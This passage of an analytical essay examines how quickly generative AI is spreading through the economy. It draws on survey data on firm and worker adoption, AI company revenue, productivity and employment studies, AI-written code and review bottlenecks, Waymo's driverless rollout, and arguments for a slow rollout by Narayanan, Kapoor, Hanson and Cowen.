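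Hanson's model shows that growth of 3% a year is not a permanent law, since that rate would have seemed absurdly fast to any farmer before 1700, but it gives less support to a change within five years. According to the essay's figures, the economy's doubling time fell from 200 years to 40 between 1765 and 1900, so the Industrial Revolution was sudden only compared with the pace of change in the farming era. Hanson gets five years by assuming that the next transition will shorten in proportion to the doubling time, and only two cases support that assumption.

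### Economic output, technical performance and military power

The evidence suggests that new technologies affect economic output after a delay. Comin and Mestieri's work links income to the depth of a technology's use, which often stays low long after the technology arrives. Hanson forecasts much faster growth, but he extrapolates from a very short data series.

AI Impacts' survey covers technical performance, which can jump by a century's worth of progress without a comparable change in prices or production. A sudden leap in an AI system's test scores would have many precedents but would not by itself imply a leap in the economy.

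Nuclear weapons are a precedent for a sudden change in military power. They do not show that AI could transform offices in three years, because their effect did not depend on businesses changing how they worked. But slow adoption by firms would not stop a single government or company from using a powerful AI capability on its own. Someone who expects slow economic change could therefore still expect AI to shift the balance of power suddenly, if one owner gained a large enough lead.

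## Generative AI in homes and firms since 2022

By November 2026, four years after the launch of ChatGPT, most working-age Americans used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code on request). But in the spring of 2026, workers used it during only about 6% of the country's working hours.

### How many people use it

*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the weekly ChatGPT user totals that OpenAI has announced: 100 million in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion, or roughly one in seven of the world's people, in September or October 2026. The total more than tripled in the year to October 2025, then grew by half in the following year. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI missed its goal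 of a billion users by early 2026 because of growing competition. If some of the users it expected went to other chatbots, growth in AI use as a whole has slowed less than ChatGPT's growth.

The best population figures for the United States come from a quarterly survey of people aged 18 to 64. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, and the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. If everyone eventually uses it, the S-curve rate, k, is about 0.39 for all adults and 0.29 for workers, so the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 11 years for all adults and 15 years for workers.

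### Why surveys of firms disagree

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three American surveys from late 2025.

| What the survey measures | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models, according to its executives | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI, according to its executives | 78% |

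The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau, which counts every firm equally. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with at least 250 provide 56% of the jobs, and these large firms use AI the most. Allen thinks the gap exists mainly because the surveys count different things. That can't be the only reason, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, weighted the bureau's survey responses by employment and got only 32%. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms may still take the Census question to mean substantial use.

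Surveys of keener groups find even higher rates of AI use. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its support programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Younger firms tend to be active users of AI, according to studies that Allen cites. We would expect this from the history of electrification if old systems slow adoption. The smallest firms also use AI more than their size alone would suggest, so the cost of starting does not seem to be a large obstacle, at least for light use.

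### The break in the Census figures

The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to how quickly firms are adopting AI, because the bureau has asked about it every two weeks since September 2023 and gets around 20,000 answers each time. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in 2023 to 5.4% in the spring of 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market*, and then to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. In November the bureau changed the question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%.

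EIG explains that the old question left out uses such as writing marketing material or organising accounts. A bakery that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could have answered no in September and yes in November without changing how it used AI. Reported use rose proportionally most in industries where such tasks have the least to do with the product. Allen found that it rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, where the product is often a document.

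On the new question, the share ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached about 22% by July, the latest figure in Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

### What the S-curve gives

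In November 2025, 18% of firms used AI, so the ratio of users to non-users was 0.22. Eight months later, 22% did, and the ratio was 0.28. The natural logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.25 in two-thirds of a year, so k is about 0.38 per year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of firms would take about 12 years, and half of all firms would use AI around the end of 2029. The table shows how much these estimates change with the choice of dates and questions.

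| Period | Question | Share of firms | k | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2025 | Old | 3.7% to 10% | 0.53 | 8 |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | New | 18% to 22% | 0.38 | 12 |
| September 2023 to July 2026 | Both, ignoring the break | 3.7% to 22% | 0.70 | 6 |

The last row is a mistake because it counts the change of wording as growth. The 12-year estimate for the rise from 10% to 90% is only an illustration. A logistic curve can be drawn through any two rising points, so the fit does not show that adoption follows one. Rounding alone gives a range from about ten years, if the true shares were 17.6% and 22.4%, to about fifteen, if they were 18.4% and 21.6%. Sampling error widens the range further.

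The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most firms without AI say it does not apply to their operations. Some of them are probably wrong, as a mill owner might have been about electricity in 1890. But if only 40% of firms ever adopt AI, k is about 0.60 and adoption passed its halfway point, 20% of firms, during these eight months.

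With those reservations, 0.38 is about two and a half times the rate for electric motors in American factories. That comparison overstates AI's lead, because the motor figures measure the share of power that motors supplied, not the share of factories that had one. North Carolina's cotton mills are a better match, since the records count any mill that used some electricity, and k was about 0.22 there. So AI is spreading among firms faster than electricity did, but by far less than the factor of ten that Jassy suggested.

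Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares what firms told the Census they would do with what they did six months later. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Executives' forecasts of their move to the cloud were much less accurate, although they were looking three years ahead.

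### How much of the work AI assists

The survey of working-age Americans also measures how much of their working time generative AI assists. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of all working hours that it assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

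If users work average hours, new users account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in the AI-assisted share of all work hours, and heavier use accounts for the rest. On that assumption, AI assisted about 14.5% of users' work time at the start and 16% at the end. Had users' reliance on AI stayed at 14.5% of their time, the increase in users alone would have raised the share of all work hours to 5.7%.

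A logistic curve through the two figures for hours has a k of about 0.26 and reaches half of all working hours around 2036 or 2037. This projection is even more speculative than the curve for firms, because no one knows what share of a nurse's or a lorry driver's day AI could ever assist.

The economists who run the survey also asked users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). With non-users counted as zero, the time saved was 1.4% of all working hours at the end of 2024, 1.8% in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. On a forty-hour week, 2.2% is about 52 minutes. The saving grew more slowly in the last year than in the six months before it, and hardly at all in the latest quarter. These are workers' own guesses, so small changes mean little.

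AI use is also limited within most jobs. In the survey, nearly 14,000 workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and said which ones AI regularly helped with. At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations. But fewer than 3% of tasks had AI use above 50% among the people who do them, and none had use above 70%. Even where almost everyone uses AI, they use it for different things. Use is also low in some work that looks easy for AI. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries used it, compared with 61% in a forecast based on their tasks. Equitable Growth suggests private records and the consequences of errors as likely reasons.

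People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. Bick and his co-authors take this as evidence that people learn by experience, and they expect use to deepen as more people gain that experience. They may be right, but people who find AI useful are also more likely to have kept using it for six months.

Consumers mostly use it lightly as well. Evans's slides of May 2026 collect the message totals that ChatGPT users reported from OpenAI's annual summaries. At least 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or less than three a day. Use seems to have deepened since then. In December 2026 OpenAI had more than 100 million paying customers, or about 8% of weekly users, up from under 7% in February. Message counts are also becoming a worse measure of use. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots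 agents* (2026), OpenAI now sells agents that monitor a customer's e-mail and calendar and act without waiting for a message.

### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of people or firms using AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

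Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also returned to an operating loss. American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited quarterly ones, so it is safest to treat the 2026 figures as unaudited.

The figure for OpenAI is weaker still. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put revenue at $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion that Axios had reported in September, citing unnamed sources. The companies' combined revenue is about $27 billion a quarter, or less than 0.1% of world output, but this sum is also imprecise because, according to Evans's slides, OpenAI reports net revenue and Anthropic reports gross. Mint's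 *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* quoted a JPMorgan Chase estimate that technology companies would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify their planned infrastructure spending by 2030.

A small number of customers seem to account for much of the growth. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers who had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900. Its revenue in that year was about 13 times the previous year's, and the company reported that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. If both figures use the same basis, customers it already had a year earlier provided roughly 70% of its revenue. Coding ranks first among companies' uses of paid AI in Evans's slides, so some of this spending is for programmers' use.

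This helps explain how revenue could multiply while the share of working hours rose by only half in nearly two years. A few firms can greatly increase their use without much effect on a national average. The survey could also miss part of the change, because an agent that works through the night adds to Anthropic's revenue but not to anybody's working hours. But revenue measures spending, and a firm can spend heavily on experiments that fail.

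### Productivity and profit

If workers used all the time they saved to produce more at their usual rate, and labour accounts for two-thirds of costs, a 2.2% time saving would raise output by nearly 1.5%. Bick and his co-authors had estimated 1.3% from earlier data, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. A 1.5% gain over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch is about 0.4 percentage points a year, whereas the computer boom added about 1.3 points a year for almost a decade. The 0.4 figure is probably too high, since some people will have used the time to finish early.

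In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of firms reported that AI had changed neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. American finance chiefs were more positive. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, they estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025, and they expected 3.0% for 2026. Both results could be right, since the average would be 1.8% if 80% of firms gained nothing and the rest gained 9% each. But the surveys had different respondents, and finance chiefs who have just approved spending on AI may be inclined to think that it worked.

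Large companies are trying more ambitious uses of AI but have not yet seen much effect on their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

This could be the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which firms are paying for reorganisation that will raise profits later. It could equally mean that many of the projects do not work. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. If no such gain has appeared by about 2029, unfinished investment will be a less plausible explanation.

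### Employment

There is little sign of mass layoffs. A regional business survey quoted in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* found that more than 60% of service firms used AI in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, but layoffs remained uncommon. Some firms had reduced hiring because of AI, while others had added staff. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that most firms in a different region expected little or no change in staffing over the next year.

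If firms respond by hiring less, the effect should appear first among people starting their careers. In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Others attribute the gap to remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are computer work that people can also do from home. New employees learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere, so firms that allow remote work may prefer to hire experienced people. Since remote work spread only about two years before ChatGPT, the two explanations predict similar timing. Exposed jobs that people can't do from home offer the best way to separate them. In the original 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported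 that such jobs showed the pattern too, which is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation. Remote work may still explain part of the gap, as may higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies.

### What each side sees

After a Census release in November 2025, before most of these figures existed, an article in Mint argued that adoption had stalled. On the old Census question, the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had recently fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. In another survey, generative AI use at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. Among working-age adults, 12.6% used it daily at work, barely more than the 12.1% of a year earlier.

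That case has not held up well. The shares of firms and workers using AI both rose during 2026. Even the growth in daily use depended on which months were compared. From November to November, instead of August to August, the same survey showed daily use growing by about a third, to 12%.

People who expect a slow rollout can accept that AI reached users very quickly and still point to the 6.3% of hours, the tasks for which most workers don't yet use it, and the unchanged share of companies reporting a profit effect. These findings are good evidence that the large economic effects had not arrived by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, since electric motors also supplied less than 5% of factory drive two decades before they passed half.

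People who expect a fast continuous takeoff point to revenue, which grew about 13-fold in a year at Anthropic, and to the young workers whom firms may already be replacing. They can also say that surveys of working hours measure AI as a tool, whereas they are forecasting AI that does whole jobs without a person. That is a fair objection to using the 6.3% as a ceiling, but it also means that today's adoption figures, however fast they rise, are little evidence that such AI is close. The figures matter even less to people who expect a discontinuous takeoff, because they expect ordinary growth until shortly before the jump.

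New surveys of the hours figure can still test the first two views. If k stays at 0.26, AI will assist about 8% of American working hours in the second quarter of 2027 and 10% a year later. A fast takeoff through ordinary firms would raise the share well above that, unless agents are by then doing so much work on their own that hours of human use no longer measure how much work AI does.

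## Software development and self-driving cars

National averages combine very different occupations. Programmers adopted generative AI earlier and used it more heavily than almost anyone else. Engineers have been racing driverless cars since 2004, but in 2026 people in most cities still could not hail one.

### How much code AI writes

According to Fortune (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts the share at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the results. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies calculated these shares themselves, and both sell AI coding tools.

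If Google's share is heading for 100%, its S-curve rate, k, is about 1.5, and the rise from 10% to 90% would take about three years. Electric motors took about thirty years in American factories, so this case would match Jassy's claim of "ten times faster".

But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that code, people still wrote 1.6 times as much as before, and if it wrote 90%, they wrote 0.8 times as much.

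Estimates outside these companies are lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new US functions in the programming language Python. According to the summary in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), this raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects run mostly by AI developers and reports traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the program. That figure is a minimum, because AI use often leaves no trace.

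### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of merged pull requests per person, with no limit on their use of AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

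Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

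The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Old factories held back electric motors in a similar way. However, the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of their larger gain.

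Human review did not keep up as the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39% of pull requests before and 21% after, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses faults that are still unnoticed.

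Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains through to the finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared adopters of AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

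| What they counted | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They also found that the number of new apps had risen in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data cannot show which.

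Demirer and colleagues explain the table with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. A simplified version is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Their estimate of 0.25 gives ρ = −3. With equal weights, chosen for illustration, and X and H both starting at 1, doubling X raises output by 21%. With unlimited X, the term X^(−3) shrinks to zero and output rises by only 26%. Better code-writing therefore soon adds little, unless AI also takes over the human part of the later stages.

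Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found the same bottleneck in records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), companies produced 30% more lines of code after adopting AI agents but did not finish significantly more features. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of submissions that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the size and complexity of features did not change either, so bigger features do not explain the result. Many companies had only recently adopted agents, so they may still learn to use them better.

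This is evidence that AI has made programmers more productive, but by much less than the share of AI-written code suggests. Demirer and colleagues' data omit most software that companies write for their own use, so the 30% increase in releases may not apply to such software.

### METR's trials

Before these studies, the best-known evidence came from an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is out of date as a description of current ones.

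METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero (METR, 2026).

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes even these results as unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, and understated the gain.

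Surveys can overstate how much AI helps people work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that developers in earlier research had overestimated their gains.

The newest experiment avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model further. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This small pilot shows that a better model can help quickly on a task with a measurable goal, but it can't estimate AI's total effect because no group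 worked without AI.

### Driverless cars from 2004 to 2026

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004. The best vehicle covered less than eight miles of a course more than 140 miles long. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and six completed a contest in mock city traffic in 2007. Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In October 2020, Waymo began offering the public paid rides with no one at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

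Most of those sixteen years went into making the cars good enough to drive without a human driver. By 2018, Arizona allowed driverless cars on its roads with few conditions, and Waymo was carrying paying passengers there, but with employees in the driver's seat. If regulation had been the main obstacle, the service could have gone driverless almost at once.

Licensing mattered more after 2020. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, nearly three years after the Phoenix service opened to the public. Some of that gap reflects San Francisco's more difficult streets. The effect of licensing is clearer in San Diego. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the state approved Waymo's expansion there in mid-August 2026, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*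 (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was opening the service to the public by 2 September. The cars must have been nearly ready, so the permit was probably the last obstacle.

With San Diego, Denver and Tampa, Waymo's service covered 14 cities. In September it completed about 1.53 million rides in California, or 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, the number of rides would take almost six years to increase tenfold.

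Waymo also has to buy cars and map each new city in detail. A shortage of cars does not seem to have limited it in the summer of 2026, since its fleet had kept growing while the share of its California miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9% between the second and third quarters. Hubbard suggests that some of this empty driving may have been to prepare for new areas, but the state's data cannot show how much time such work takes.

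The cars are also not fully independent yet. Waymo's remote staff helped them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per hundred rides. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Weekly rides averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, and Hubbard notes that the timing of the drop matches the pause.

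In the same quarter Waymo reported 201 collisions, down from 291 the quarter before, although its cars drove 18% further. That is 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California has published comparable figures. The state counts any contact, however minor, so this rate is not comparable with human drivers' accident statistics, which leave out most small bumps.

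### Why driving took so much longer

Starting dates explain part of the difference. Work on driverless cars began before the advances in image recognition that started in 2012, while AI coding tools could build on another decade of progress. But the gap remains if we count from the first usable products. GitHub's Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, came out in June 2022, and less than four years later AI was writing three-quarters of Google's new code. Waymo had reached 14 cities nearly six years after its Phoenix launch.

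Results are much easier to check in software. A programmer can run thousands of tests on new code within minutes, although tests do not catch everything and someone must still decide whether the code does what the firm needs. Safe driving takes much longer to demonstrate because serious accidents are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, the chance of no deaths in m hundred million miles would be exp(−1.2m), which falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. A company would therefore need to drive about that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would need almost two years. In principle, a major change to the software would restart the count. Simulations and data on lesser crashes give earlier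 but less direct evidence.

Whether an imperfect system is useful also depends on how much harm its errors do. A coding assistant that is often wrong can still save time, because the programmer can discard its mistakes. A taxi that drives itself correctly 99% of the time still needs a human driver, so the owner saves no wages. Companies therefore had to make their cars very reliable before they could run a driverless service. Even then, one accident can end a business. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, abandoned the robotaxi business the following year.

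Physical equipment slows the spread of driverless cars even once they work, because each car costs money to build, charge, clean and repair. By contrast, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Waymo also has to satisfy the rules of each state where it operates, while nobody needs a licence to write ordinary software.

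Programmers can also build and improve their own AI tools. During the study by He and colleagues, the company introduced AI agents made by its own staff. Factory owners had to wait for specialists who knew how to use electric motors, but programmers who use AI tools are themselves the specialists. Taxi passengers cannot improve a self-driving car, and taxi drivers have little reason to help it replace them.

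The serious harm that errors can cause and the difficulty of checking for them seem to have mattered most, because they explain why thirteen years passed between cars that could finish a contest in mock traffic and cars that could carry the public. Licensing and equipment mainly affected how fast the service spread afterwards.

### Which other jobs are similar?

A data analyst at a retail company has a job much like a programmer's. The analyst can compare an AI system's totals with known sales figures, correct a bad chart before anyone acts on it, and write a small program to automate next month's report. The analyst needs no licence or special equipment. Checking the report's recommendations is harder, so review may become the bottleneck here too.

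An anaesthetist's job is more like driving than software development. A mistake can kill the patient, rare complications show up in the data only after many operations, and an AI system would need equipment that can give drugs and keep a patient breathing. Regulators would have to approve the system, and hospitals would probably keep an anaesthetist in the room until it was extremely reliable, so it would save much less money until then.

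## The argument that AI will take decades

The best-known case for a slow rollout is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. A main example is driverless cars, which they compare with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. In both cases, better systems produced better data, which produced better systems. But AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anybody, whereas each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, so the cars took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most consequential uses of AI to progress slowly for the same reason.

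They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the view that AI is a separate, superintelligent species that shapes its own future. They describe what they consider the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to it.

### A speed limit at every stage

They argue that each of the four stages (invention, application, adoption and diffusion) has its own speed limit. The table lists these limits alongside the examples from Narayanan's World Bank slides.

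| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Products have to be reliable, and much of the knowledge they need is private or unwritten |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People have to learn what a tool is good for and change their habits |
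| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Firms, social norms and laws have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limits on invention. They suspect that AI research is less original than its volume suggests, and point to an analysis of over a billion citations that found new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. But they intend their argument to hold even if researchers could speed up invention without limit, because a new method has no economic effect until somebody builds a product on it and other people use it.

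AI products take time to develop partly because organisations rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI system may have to learn this knowledge separately in each industry, or even in each firm, and privacy rules can prevent what it learns at one firm from being used at another. General methods also still require ordinary engineering. For example, social media companies use increasingly general AI models to recommend posts, but the software around those models can still run to about a million lines.

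For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge. AI would change the profession most by taking on tasks such as preparing court filings, but these are the hardest to test because they require judgement and have no single right answer.

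In high-stakes uses, safety adds further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped collect about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment.

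For less dangerous uses of AI, the argument relies on Paul David's history of electrification, in which factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them. This evidence is weaker than the argument's proponents suggest, because expensive power explains much of the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the economy to adjust as AI takes over tasks. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of that task falls and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. On this view, AI will not suddenly become able to do most of the economy's work, because which tasks are valuable keeps changing.

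### Limits outside the AI system

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, reduces the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. AI that improves itself would still face limits outside the system, such as the time researchers need to see what a new drug does to patients.

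The guide adds that even useful AI might achieve little. Earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that computers handle well, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or other outside constraints. Competition can also cancel out the gains in law and scientific research. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write longer filings, each side has more to read and the dispute may end no sooner.

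The guide says this thesis is so widely accepted that many readers find it "almost tautological". That description fits the claim that capability and impact are different, but it doesn't follow that the steps between them take decades. Someone could accept that every step is necessary and still expect AI to complete them all in five years, so the timetable depends on the evidence about each step.

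### Hanson on booms and Cowen on bottlenecks

Robin Hanson expects current AI to take decades to spread, though his model of past growth suggests that a much faster economy may eventually arrive. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, he compares the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Enthusiasts said that the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete. But economists such as Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained much of the "new economy" with those rules, and the internet's large effects took far longer than the enthusiasts had promised. Hanson counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and excitement about automation rose together. The first three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end soon.

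The management scholar Andrew McAfee accepts this history but expects generative AI to spread faster, since it is delivered over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that earning money from AI takes much more than access and ease of use. He wants to see a noticeable effect on economic growth or on the share of people in work. He also says he can see the big picture without following the technical details. That is sensible if AI resembles its predecessors, because technical excitement misled people in earlier booms. But if AI were an exception, he would learn of it only once its effects appeared in the economic statistics.

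The economist Tyler Cowen gives more specific reasons. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, begins with what economists call cost disease: sectors where productivity grows slowly tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time. Suppose half of all workers are in a sector where AI raises output per worker by 10% a year, the other half are in one where nothing improves, and consumers want the two products in fixed proportions. Workers then have to keep moving to the slow sector to maintain the balance. Total output after t years, relative to the start, is

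Y(t) = 1/(0.5 × 1.1^(−t) + 0.5)

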